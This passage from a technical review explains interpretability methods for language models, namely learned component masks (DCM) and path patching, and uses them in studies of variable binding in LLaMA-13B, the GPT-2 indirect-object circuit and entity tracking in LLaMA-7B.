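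The search produces fractional mask values, which a researcher must round to get a list of components. Rounding can change the model's behaviour. S, which operation invariance should exclude, again serves as an example, on the same prompts as before. We assume, with invented numbers, that the lead of the answer 8 over the alternate prompt's answer falls linearly as the patched share of S rises from 0 to 1. It falls from +2 to −4 on the dependence triple and from +6 to −2 on the invariance triple.

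| Share of S patched | Dependence: lead of 8 over 11 (target 11) | Invariance: lead of 8 over 4 (target 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2, answers 8, misses | +6, answers 8, hits |
| 0.5 | −1, answers 11, hits | +2, answers 8, hits |
| 1 | −4, answers 11, hits | −2, answers 4, misses |

S meets both targets when it is half-patched, but misses one if the mask is rounded in either direction. Half-patching works only because the outputs for the two triples change at different points, a third and three quarters of the way to a full patch, which has nothing to do with whether S carries the value of x.

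Whether an optimiser would settle on such a mask depends on the mismatch measure. Suppose the measure is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, calculated over only the two answers in each column. The loss is then lowest at a patched share of about 0.55, because the measure barely decreases once the target is clearly more likely than the other answer. Rounding would turn 0.55 into 1, and invariance would fail.

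With raw logit differences, raising the patching weight on S from 0 to 1 linearly lowers the dependence loss by 6 and raises the invariance loss by 8, so the optimiser drives the weight to 0. In general, if the logits respond linearly to a weight, the square-root penalty makes the total loss concave, and its minimum is at 0 or 1. DCM's original loss can leave a weight at a fraction only where the network responds nonlinearly.

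The weakness of logit differences is that they have no upper limit. If patching S had moved the dependence lead by 9 instead of 6, the gain would have outweighed the loss of 8 on invariance, and the search would have kept S fully patched even though doing so fails one of the two desiderata. A low total loss doesn't prove that each desideratum holds, so it makes sense to report accuracy on each separately, using the rounded mask.

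Davies and colleagues found that rounding the mask weights to 0 or 1 typically had little effect on how well their masks met the desiderata, which they attribute to the sparsity penalty. However, Yan and colleagues found that DCM's weights did not settle at 0 and 1 on a gender-bias task.

### No guarantee of the best set

Gradient descent follows the slope from wherever it starts, and it can stop at a mask that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. The two redundant heads from earlier give a simple case. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their patched shares, and suppose the logit difference in favour of the alternate answer is

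$$LD = -4 + 8\,p_1 p_2$$

Patching both heads gives +4, while patching either one alone leaves it at −4. The slope with respect to $p_1$ is $8p_2$. If both shares start at 0, both slopes are 0 and the search never moves. If both start at 0.5 under the same objective, each slope is 4 while the penalty slope is only 0.71λ, so the search reaches the right answer for any reasonable λ.

A late component can also hide an earlier one. If the search patches S fully, S passes on only its stored activation, so V loses any effect it had through S, and its slope disappears too. More precisely, the influence that reaches the output through component $j$ shrinks in proportion to $w_j$. In this example, the invariance triples should make the search drop S, but with a weaker set of desiderata it could keep S.

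Yan and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not guarantee a global minimum. They checked their search against the true optimum for sets of one component, where every option can be tried. On DistilGPT2, a small distilled version of GPT-2, the search found the best component in two of three tests, and in the third it chose one that scored 0.012 when the best scored 0.013. This check is not possible for sets of ten components chosen from 1,640, because there are too many sets to try. Repeating the search from several starting points would reveal some failures, and agreement between the runs would be weak evidence that the search had succeeded.

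### Where learned masks came from

Learned masks began as a way to make networks smaller. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, wanted to remove as many of a network's parameters as possible during training by directly penalising the number of non-zero parameters. They faced the same two obstacles as DCM: the count is not differentiable, and $|\theta|$ parameters have $2^{|\theta|}$ possible subsets.

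Their solution was to make the gates random. Each parameter gets a gate $z$ that multiplies it, and training adjusts how likely the gate is to be open. To draw a gate, the method takes a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, computes

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

then stretches $s$ from the range (0, 1) to a slightly wider one, such as (−0.1, 1.1), and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1. The learned number is $\log \alpha$, and β controls how sharply the draws cluster near the ends. Thanks to the clipping, many draws are exactly 0 or exactly 1. In one example in the paper, about half of them are. The probability that a gate is not zero has a simple formula with a slope, so the expected count can go straight into the loss.

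Davies and colleagues cite this paper for their sparsity penalty, but they took its aim more than its method. Louizos and colleagues discuss penalties with exponents below 1, which shrink large values less than ℓ1 does, as a step toward penalizing the true count, but then use random gates instead. DCM's weights involve no randomness, which makes the search simpler, but training may never test a component with its weight at exactly 0 or 1, values that random gates often take. Random gates are still used in work such as *ConSA* (2026), which learns one for each attention head of a pretrained model to decide which heads can switch from full attention to a form that needs less compute and is limited to nearby tokens.

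Interpretability researchers then applied masks to trained models. In 2020 De Cao and colleagues introduced differentiable masking, a method that learns which input tokens can be masked without changing the model's prediction. In 2021 Cao and colleagues introduced subnetwork probing, which masks the weights of a pretrained model to find a subnetwork that can perform a linguistic task.

Much of this work judges a mask by what the model can still do when the mask is applied. For example, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns scores for the components of a large model by minimising the divergence between the intact model's output probabilities and those of the masked model. Keeping every component would make this divergence zero, so an ℓ1 penalty raises the loss for each component kept.

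DCM uses the same kind of optimisation, but its target is often a new output that the researcher has specified. Davies and colleagues contrast this with automated edge-tracing, which looks for parts that preserve a behaviour, whereas their patches can also change it. DCM also keeps everything outside the selected set running as usual, whereas a pruned circuit has to perform the whole task by itself because pruning removes or disables everything else. The set can therefore be as small as the components that fetch x, while the rest of the model does the addition.

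## The first test: where LLaMA-13B copies a variable's value

Davies and colleagues tested DCM on one model, LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in 2023. They presented the result at a workshop as a proof of concept. They looked for a single set of components that, for both addition and subtraction, copies the value of x to the final token before the model does the arithmetic.

The mask had 1,640 weights, one for each of the 40 attention heads and the MLP block in each layer, and it patched only the final token. The researchers trained it on 90 problems and tested it on another 90, all with two-digit values for x and y and a plus or minus sign. They made each first digit from 1 to 9 equally common in the answers, because otherwise a mask could have scored well by pushing the model toward one frequent digit. They used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01 and set the sparsity strength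 λ to 0.03.

There were 18 times as many weights as training problems, so a mask could fit the training set by accident. A mask should therefore be judged on its test results.

### One desideratum against two

The table gives the first-digit accuracy on test problems, measured against the alternate prompt's answer for value dependence and the original's for operation invariance.

| Mask trained on | Value dependence (+, −) | Operation invariance (+, −) | Value dependence (×) | Operation invariance (+, ×) |
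|---|---|---|---|---|
| no mask, nothing patched | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| value dependence only (10 components) | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| both desiderata (10 components) | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

With nothing patched, operation invariance is the model's ordinary accuracy, so a mask can't be expected to do much better than 91% on addition and subtraction. The 18% for value dependence is not far above chance, since two unrelated answers would share a first digit about one time in nine.

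The mask trained on value dependence alone changed the model's answer to the alternate prompt's answer on 93% of the problems. It also changed the answer when only the operation differed, so operation invariance was 11%. Training the mask on both desiderata lowered value dependence by nine points and raised operation invariance to 82%.

Davies and colleagues then tested both masks on multiplication, which had played no part in training. The 84% for value dependence is weak evidence by itself, because the other mask reached 82%, and any set of components that carries the finished product would score as well. Swapping addition and multiplication separates the two masks much more clearly, at 91% against 13%, but high invariance is also weak evidence by itself, since an unpatched model scores 93%. The two results are persuasive together because the same ten components changed the answer when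 x changed and left it unchanged when the operation changed. If the search had merely picked up quirks of the 90 training problems, we would expect a worse result on multiplication.

### Heads in the middle, MLP blocks near the end

The search with both desiderata returned one MLP block, MLP 27, and nine attention heads: head 11 in layer 11, heads 0 and 7 in layer 12, heads 11 and 25 in layer 15, head 17 in layer 17, heads 11 and 18 in layer 18, and head 20 in layer 19. The search with value dependence alone returned no heads and ten MLP blocks: MLPs 18, 27 to 33, 35 and 36.

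The nine heads are about where the hypothesis predicts, early enough to leave about half of the layers for the arithmetic. Nine of the ten MLP blocks are in the last third of the network, where little computation remains except selecting the output digit.

When value dependence was the only requirement, the search chose the late MLP blocks over the heads because the blocks meet it better, though the heads meet it too. Patching the heads gives the model a new x, but the model must still do the sum and can get it wrong. Patching the late blocks probably inserts most of a finished answer. With the same number of components, patching the blocks scores 93% and patching the heads scores 84%. Inserting a mostly finished answer would also explain the 11% on operation invariance, which component S failed in the earlier example for the same reason. Davies and colleagues offer this only as a possible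 explanation. They did not test it with a third-value triple, which would have distinguished a copied value from a copied answer.

A study of a later model provides some indirect support. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied plain sums such as "42 + 20 - 15" in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. They let the last token read from the number tokens only in layers 15 and 16, and they kept the other tokens from exchanging information about the particular numbers. On sums of three numbers that the full model solved, the restricted model still got 99.5% right. They also used the logit lens, which decodes the last token's stream after each layer as if that layer were the final one. The right answer began to appear reliably among the top three candidates around layer 24.

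Scaled to 40 layers, these figures would put the arrival of the numbers at about layers 19 and 20 and the answer at about layer 30. In LLaMA-13B, the heads are in layers 11 to 19 and the late MLP blocks are in layers 27 to 36, so the order matches and the depths are roughly similar. The comparison is loose because two models may spread a computation over their layers in different proportions.

Mamidanna and colleagues also found that different operations share heads. They removed heads from layers 15 and 16 one at a time, each time choosing the least important one left. Five of the 64 heads were enough to keep accuracy at about 95% on A + B + C, and eight were enough on A + B − C. Four heads were in both groups. Operation invariance depends on this kind of sharing, which the researchers found by a different method.

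The role of MLP 27 is less clear. It is the only component on both of the LLaMA-13B lists, it cannot read from another token, and it comes eight layers after the last of the nine heads. It might convert the copied value into a form that later layers use. It might also carry part of the answer but affect operation invariance too little for the search to exclude it. Davies and colleagues count it as part of the copying circuitry but do not report how the nine heads perform without it.

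### How far the evidence goes

When Davies and colleagues varied λ, masks with fewer than about ten components had low value dependence on multiplication as well as on addition and subtraction. For the mask trained on value dependence alone, no λ they tried gave high accuracy on both desiderata, so the poor result in the table is not due to an unlucky choice of λ.

The test set is small. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/45, rounded, which suggests that each desideratum was tested on half of the 90 test problems. If so, 84% means 38 problems out of 45, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 92%, and the fall in operation invariance from 91% to 82% is a difference of four problems. The researchers also chose λ using accuracy on held-out problems, which may make the figures for addition and subtraction slightly too favourable. The main contrast still holds, because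 chance can't explain a gap between 82% and 11%, but we should ignore differences of a few points.

Scoring only the first digit leaves some doubt about how much of x the components hold. Suppose the original prompt has x=61 and y=22, and the alternate has x=74. Transferring the full value of x would give 74 + 22 = 96. A mask that transferred only the tens digit would give 71 + 22 = 93, which counts as correct because it also starts with 9. Such a mask would fail only when the missing digit creates or removes a carry (or a borrow, in subtraction), which happens about a third of the time with random digits. An accuracy of 84% is therefore mild evidence that the components hold more than the tens digit.

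The experiment also lacks a baseline, because Davies and colleagues did not rank the 1,640 components by individual effect and compare the top ten with those their method found. It therefore doesn't show that patching components one by one often misses components that work together, or that it is slow, as they argue on their project page, though both may be true. They planned a comparison with causal tracing and automated edge-tracing, and a rerun on the same task followed only in 2026.

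### Binding before the final token

Variable binding means associating a name with a value. The ten components seem to handle the end of this process, copying the value to the equals sign. To fetch 61 instead of 22, a head needs some way to tell which number belongs to x. Later studies suggest that transformers prepare this information at earlier tokens, where Davies and colleagues did not search.

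Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a small transformer on almost the same task. It has two layers with one head each, and it sees problems such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19". There are 12 variable names, and addition is modulo 59, so the count returns to 0 after 58. Because they could inspect every weight, they were able to describe the whole procedure:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable name just before it and stores a copy of the name. The equals sign attends to the two terms of the sum and stores those.
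2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose stored name matches one of its own.
3. The MLP block in the second layer adds the numbers that the head has delivered.

If the sum contains a number directly, the head delivers that number, and the MLP block gets nearly the same input as when the number comes from a variable. Running only the last step on all pairs of numbers gave the right sum in 99.94% of cases.

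This is the copy-then-compute arrangement that Davies and colleagues had hypothesised, so the result shows that training can produce it. The result is weaker evidence about what LLaMA-13B does. Exoo and colleagues removed the MLP block from the first layer because the task didn't need it, which left the network almost nowhere to do the addition except after the copying. Their network also learned only addition, so it never had to reuse the copying step for another operation.

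In Llama-3-8B, the direct route from number to last token is not enough when the prompt contains variables. Mamidanna and colleagues tried prompts that assign two numbers to a and b in Python and print the sum. The full model got 99.9% right. The restricted model, which did well on plain sums, solved only 0.1% of the problems the full model solved. With assigned variables, the values apparently reach the last token through tokens in between, or in layers other than 15 and 16.

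Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) observed such a route directly in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the model had to give the value of the variable named on the last line. This could mean following a chain from w to j to k to 2 while ignoring other chains in the same program. The model learned to do this with over 99.9% accuracy.

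They then changed the digit at the start of the chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original, one token and layer at a time. The new digit moved from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next, and reached the final token only at the end. Heads 6.5 and 7.7 (written as layer and head number) were important for the first hop, and heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 for the second and third. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 then moved the result to the final token. A search limited to the final token could have found only the last three of these eight heads.

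The network also kept a shortcut from early in training, when it mostly answered with the digit on the first line and reached 56% accuracy. After it learned to follow chains, it still used the shortcut for many programs whose answer was on the first line, sending the digit to the final token as early as layer 1. The two mechanisms look the same on ordinary test programs, but on programs much shorter or longer than those in training, accuracy dropped sharply for first-line answers and stayed high for other answers.

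A short arithmetic template could allow a similar shortcut in LLaMA-13B. If x always comes first in the prompt, a head that copies the first number will satisfy both desiderata without using the variable's name. Including some prompts that assign y before x would distinguish a head that uses the name from one that uses the position.

To study how their network stores names and numbers at the assignment tokens, Wu and colleagues selected ten directions in the stream that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the variable name. Swapping the number directions between two programs had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping the name directions did so 87% of the time. However, linear classifiers used to read the value of every assigned variable from a single token's stream were at most 31% accurate. The network does not seem to keep a complete table of variables in one place, at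 least not in a form that a linear classifier can read. It seems to move only the values it needs.

Feng and Steinhardt found something similar in pretrained models in 2024. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, all sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models attach a marker vector to an entity and a matching one to its attribute. If LLaMA-13B marks x and its value this way, the nine heads could be reading the marker, but we can't tell from the final-token experiment.

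### Whether other models use the same kind of head

A natural way to find copying heads in a new model is to pick those whose attention pattern runs from the final token to the right value. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this approach on three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses only part of its network for each token. The prompts had the form "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". For each model, Xu chose the five heads that ranked highest by attention pattern and ablated them by replacing their outputs with an average.

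In Pythia, ablating the five heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them mainly attended to the first token of the prompt, whatever it was, and had apparently been interfering with the answer. Excluding heads of this type produced a set whose ablation reduced accuracy by 16 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where it removed the heads that performed the subtask.

The chosen heads contributed in the other two models but were not the most important. Ablating them lowered OLMo's score by 27 points and OLMoE's by 9, while ablating the heads that attend from each token to the previous one lowered the scores by 32 and 38 points. In the network that Exoo and colleagues trained, a head of this kind binds each number to its name, so the result fits the idea that much of the binding happens before the final token. But Xu did not trace what information these heads carry, and they may matter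 for other reasons.

Pythia is a poor test case, since it named the right city only about half the time to begin with. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so some of the differences might come from the random starting point. Even so, when Xu included three other tasks, no two of the twelve combinations of task and model depended mainly on the same type of head to a similar degree.

DCM would be less likely to make the mistake that Xu found in Pythia, because it selects components by how patching them changes the output, not by where they attend. But although LLaMA-13B appears to copy variables with mid-network heads, other models may not. A researcher would have to run the search again for each model, and probably at other tokens besides the last one.

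## Path patching, and its combination with desiderata on entity tracking

In the 12-layer network that Wu and colleagues trained, five of the eight heads that moved a value through the program did so before the final token. Once researchers have found the heads at the final token, they can use path patching to find the earlier ones by testing which heads feed into those at the final token. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this technique. Prakash and colleagues later used path patching to find a circuit and DCM to test what each part of it carries.

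### Patching a single route

Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of the patched component, while path patching limits the change to one route, from a sender to a receiver. In the earlier arithmetic example, V carried the value of x and S carried the answer. If we replace V's 6 with a 9 and let S recompute, the answer goes from 8 to 11, which is V's total effect. If we make the same replacement but hold S at its original value, the answer stays at 8, so V has no direct effect on the output. If only S receives the altered V, the answer is 11 again, so all of V's effect goes through S.

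The receiver can be the final token's stream after the last layer, or the query, key or value input to a later attention head. A head computes a query vector at the position it is writing to and a key vector at each position it could read from, and attends most strongly where the two match. It also computes a value vector at each position and copies a weighted sum of these. A sender can therefore change where a later head attends by changing that head's queries or keys, or change what the head copies by changing its values.

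Wang and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and the alternate prompt, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation from the alternate prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original activation, but let the MLP blocks recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, set only the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.
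5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

Step 2 blocks indirect paths through other heads by preventing those heads from responding to the change in the sender. Step 4 lets the receiver affect the rest of the model as usual.

Because step 2 recomputes the MLP blocks, an effect counts as "direct" here if it doesn't pass through another attention head. The stricter definition given earlier also holds the MLP blocks fixed. If S were an MLP block, V would have a large direct effect on the output under Wang and colleagues' procedure and none under the stricter definition. The nine heads in LLaMA-13B may be an example, since they seem to copy a number that later MLP blocks use.

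### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to indirect object identification, the task of completing prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One way to solve it is to discard the name that occurs twice and output the other. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the alternate prompts, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar but removes the repetition.

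They started from the output and worked backwards, using the heads found at each stage as the receivers for the next. The table gives the main results, with heads written as layer and head number.

| Receiver | Senders | Where the senders attend | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| final stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the last token to "Mary" | name movers |
| queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the last token to the second "John" | S-inhibition heads (S for subject) |
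| values of the S-inhibition heads | two heads | from the second "John" to the first | duplicate token heads |
| values of the S-inhibition heads | two heads | from the second "John" to the token after the first | induction heads |
| keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | from the token after the first "John" back to that "John" | previous token heads |

Heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the last token, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that lower the logit of the correct name. It remains a standard point of comparison, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task partly because researchers already know so much about the circuit.

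The S-inhibition heads illustrate why direct and total effects need to be separated. They influence the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so they would rank low by direct effect on the logits. They might rank near the name movers by total effect, but that ranking would not show that they act through the name movers.

Path patching does not show whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John", which the name movers should avoid, or the position where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues went back to ordinary patching and designed sentences that separate the two. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is now where "Mary" was. Patching the heads from this sentence should change nothing if they carry the name, but should make the name movers avoid "Mary" if they carry the position.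 The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary". When the researchers kept the positions and used random names, it fell only to 2.45. The heads apparently carry both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect.

These sentences work like the triples in a desideratum, since each hypothesis predicts a particular output after the patch. However, Wang and colleagues already had the four heads and only needed to test them, while DCM also searches for the heads.

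### Where the researcher's judgement comes in

Path patching scores every sender, but the researcher chooses the cut-off. Wang and colleagues say they chose a 2% cut-off arbitrarily for one group of eight heads, but that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to the circuit.

Grouping the heads also takes judgement. The duplicate token heads and the induction heads send information along the same path, so Wang and colleagues told them apart by their attention patterns. Three other heads had less distinct patterns, and the researchers labelled them "fuzzy" versions of these types. They also list several checks on both types that they did not have time to run.

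Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) made some of this more exact in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They let a researcher name any set of paths as the ones that matter, then feed an alternate prompt into all the other paths and measure how much the output changes. If the hypothesis is right, it should not change. DCM does the reverse, patching the components that should matter and checking for a specified change. To treat paths separately, they give each path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, the output becomes

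$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In an ordinary run, all four copies of $x$ are the same. Replacing only $x_3$ changes the path through both layers but not the direct path from $f_0$ to the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" and then sees "A" again predicts "B". In this account, a previous token head marks B as following A, and an induction head looks for the mark and copies B. In a small two-layer model, these paths explained only 28% of what the induction heads contributed to the model's predictions. The researchers then added paths in several rounds, after looking at attention patterns and at the words where their version of the model went wrong, and reached 73.5%. They could tell from the score that the first hypothesis was too simple, but they had to think of better ones themselves, which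 they call labour intensive.

In another of their experiments, the choice of alternate prompt changed which heads looked important. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, whereas patching the head from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. The head seems to respond to the presence of a number before the hyphen, regardless of which number it is. A researcher looking for heads that use the particular number should therefore exclude it, but would do so only when patching from a prompt with a different number.

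### Backup heads, completeness and minimality

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the right name to the output. They call these heads backup name movers and included eight of them in the circuit. They suspect that the backups developed because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues later measured a similar compensation effect in a 7-billion-parameter model.

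Faithfulness can't reveal missing backups, because a circuit without them still does the task. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components whose majority vote determines the output. Any majority of them gives the same output as the full set, so a circuit can be perfectly faithful with almost half of the components missing. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit.

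A circuit is complete if it and the model respond in the same way to losing the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is the name movers and the circuit lacks the backups, the circuit will fail while the full model carries on, and the gap will be large.

A circuit is minimal if it has no idle heads. For every head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that

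$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, meaning that $v$ matters once $K$ is gone. A backup head passes this test if $K$ contains the heads it stands in for.

Every head in the circuit had a minimality score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. The circuit did less well on completeness. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups produced small gaps between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, out of a total logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit still lacks something that the model can use. It also recovered only 87% of the full logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backups and the two opposing heads was more faithful, coming within about 3% of the model, although it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

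### Which object is in Box F?

Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking using prompts that list the contents of seven boxes, beginning with "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple". The object comes before the box in the list and after it in the question, so the model can't succeed by continuing a repeated phrase. LLaMA-7B answers 66% of these prompts correctly, compared with 14% by chance.

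They ran path patching on 300 prompts, each paired with an alternate prompt that had random objects, labels and question. They scored each path by the relative fall in the probability of the right object. Working back from the output, they found four groups of heads:

- Group A, at the last token, attends to the right object and affects the output directly.
- Group B, also at the last token, feeds the queries of group A and so affects where group A attends.
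- Group C, at the box label in the question, feeds the values of group B.
- Group D, at the earlier mention of the same label, feeds the values of group C.

The ranking had no natural cut-off, and the researchers kept 50, 10, 25 and 5 heads in the four groups, 90 in total. They then removed heads whose minimality score was below 1%, which left 40, 7, 20 and 5. Each of the remaining 72 is a pair of a head and a token position. Four heads appear in more than one group, so the circuit has 67 different heads.

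The model still answered 66% of the prompts correctly when every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average and all MLP blocks were left in place. This is a faithfulness of 1.00. Random circuits of the same size scored 0%.

A circuit can get a perfect score even if it lacks some helpful heads, because ablating heads that lower accuracy can offset the loss. LLaMA-7B seems to have such harmful heads. With a larger circuit that the researchers had found in a related model, it answered 77% correctly, 11 points more than with all of its heads.

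### Three desiderata for what the heads carry

Path patching showed that group B influences where group A attends. B might do this by carrying the label of the box in the question, the object itself, or the object's place in the list. Prakash and colleagues wrote a desideratum for each possibility. Their published examples use three boxes and share one original prompt, in which the document is in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z. The question is about Box X, so the answer is "document". The alternate prompts all put the book in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C, and differ from one another only in the question.

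| Desideratum | End of the alternate prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|
| object | Box B contains the | cup |
| label | Box Y contains the | pot |
| position | Box C contains the | cross |

On the position triple, the alternate prompt's answer is "computer", the third object in its list. Suppose we patch a component from this prompt into the original. If the component carries the object, the model should answer "computer". If it carries the label C, the model has nothing to retrieve, because the original has no Box C. If it carries the position "third", the model should answer "cross", the third object in the original list. "Cross" is a third-value target, so a component that only carries a finished answer can't produce it.

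The label triple instead isolates its property with an alternate prompt that asks about Box Y, which is not in that prompt's list. The alternate prompt therefore has no correct object and no correct position, so only the label can lead the model to "pot".

The object desideratum is weaker because its target is the alternate prompt's own answer. Any component that carries the answer will satisfy it, as the late MLP blocks did in LLaMA-13B. It can show that group A carries the object, but not how group A obtains it.

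The researchers trained a separate mask for each group and each desideratum, on 1,000 examples. All 40 heads in group A carried the object, while 5 of the 7 in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C carried the position. This suggests that group C works out where the right object is in the list, group B brings this position to the last token, and group A uses it to find the object and copy it. Prakash and colleagues were surprised that the model used position, because they had expected it to pass along the label or the object.

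The head counts don't show how much each head contributes. The penalty was only 0.01 per patched head, so a head was worth including if it raised the target's logit by more than that. A stronger penalty might have left far fewer than 40 heads in group A.

Patching accuracy is a better guide to the size of the effect. For the position heads in group B, Prakash and colleagues varied the alternate prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, such as adding unrelated text before the list or removing the commas. The answer changed to the target in 34% to 38% of cases, well above the 14% expected from picking one of the seven objects at random. In most cases, though, the model still gave another answer.

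Prakash and colleagues used further variations to narrow down what "position" means. When the alternate prompt had an extra object and box at the start of the list, and they chose the target on the assumption that the model would not count them, accuracy fell to 25%. When one clause said that an object was *not* in a box, accuracy fell to 18%. They speculate that the model counts pairs of objects and boxes from the start of the prompt, and also tracks how the object relates to the box.

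Group D met none of the three desiderata. The researchers named its heads "structure readers" because they attend mainly to tokens in their own clause, but they acknowledge that the function of these heads is still unknown. Path patching finds the connections between components, and desiderata test what passes along them. Path patching had shown where group D is and which heads it feeds. However good its search was, DCM could have shown what the group carries only if one of the triples had tested for the right property.

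### What the circuit leaves out

Prakash and colleagues also tested completeness by removing one group at a time from the circuit and from the full model.

| Group removed | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 66% | 66% |
| A | 19% | 0% |
| B | 23% | 2% |
| C | 4% | 2% |
| D | 58% | 46% |

Removing group A, B or D impairs the full model noticeably less than the circuit, so heads outside the circuit must be able to do part of the removed group's work. These heads may always contribute, or they may be backups that become active only when others are missing. Prakash and colleagues mention both possibilities but do not distinguish between them. Measuring the heads' direct effects before and after removing a group, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers, could do so.

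### The same circuit in fine-tuned models

The study mainly aimed to find out what changes when developers fine-tune a model, or train it further on more specific data. The researchers tested the 72 head-and-position pairs from LLaMA-7B, unchanged, in three fine-tuned versions. Faithfulness was 0.97 in Vicuna-7B, which was trained on user conversations, and 0.89 and 0.88 in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which were both trained on arithmetic. The two arithmetic models are better at entity tracking, with 82% accuracy. The heads that DCM had selected in LLaMA-7B performed the same functions in all three versions.

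To find the source of the improvement, the researchers inserted activations from the models fine-tuned on arithmetic into LLaMA-7B on the same prompt. Replacing only the outputs of the object-carrying heads raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthened a mechanism LLaMA-7B already had.

Their further claim that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit is less well supported. Separate searches found circuits of 175 heads each in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, against 72 in LLaMA-7B. But before pruning, the researchers kept the top 200 candidates in the two fine-tuned models and only the top 90 in LLaMA-7B, so some of the difference comes from these cut-offs. The Goat-7B circuit also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 77%, so some of its additional heads may have been useful before any fine-tuning.

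### When the contents of the boxes change

In the 2024 study, no objects moved after the first sentence. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B for comparison.

They first tested whether the model keeps an up-to-date record of every box's contents. Linear classifiers on the last token's residual stream predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy. Classifiers that predicted which box an object was in, regardless of the question, were less than 30% accurate on the objects mentioned in the prompt. The model seems to gather the information it needs once it reaches the question, much as Wu and colleagues' network moved only the values it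 needed.

For objects added with "put", path patching again found four groups of heads arranged as in LLaMA-7B. Groups A and B partly overlapped with their counterparts in the circuit for the initial list, while groups C and D shared few heads with theirs. But when the researchers patched one group at a time between the two circuits, group D was the most similar in function. Using a version of DCM that masks directions in the residual stream, they found that much the same directions carry the position of both listed and added objects. Prakash and colleagues had reported a similar use of position in a 2025 study of how models track characters' beliefs.

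Tang and colleagues conclude that group D binds objects to box labels, which is a more specific role than "structure reader". In a separate experiment, they erased a signal at the box label that marks an object as present. The model tended to leave out the object it had just been told to put there, while still listing the others. They think group D probably uses this signal. The evidence comes from CodeLlama-13B, so it suggests what group D does in LLaMA-7B but doesn't establish it.

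Tang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found that models bind entities in at least three ways, and that position is most reliable near the beginning and end of a list. If this is true of LLaMA-7B, it might explain why patching the position heads produced the target in only about a third of cases.

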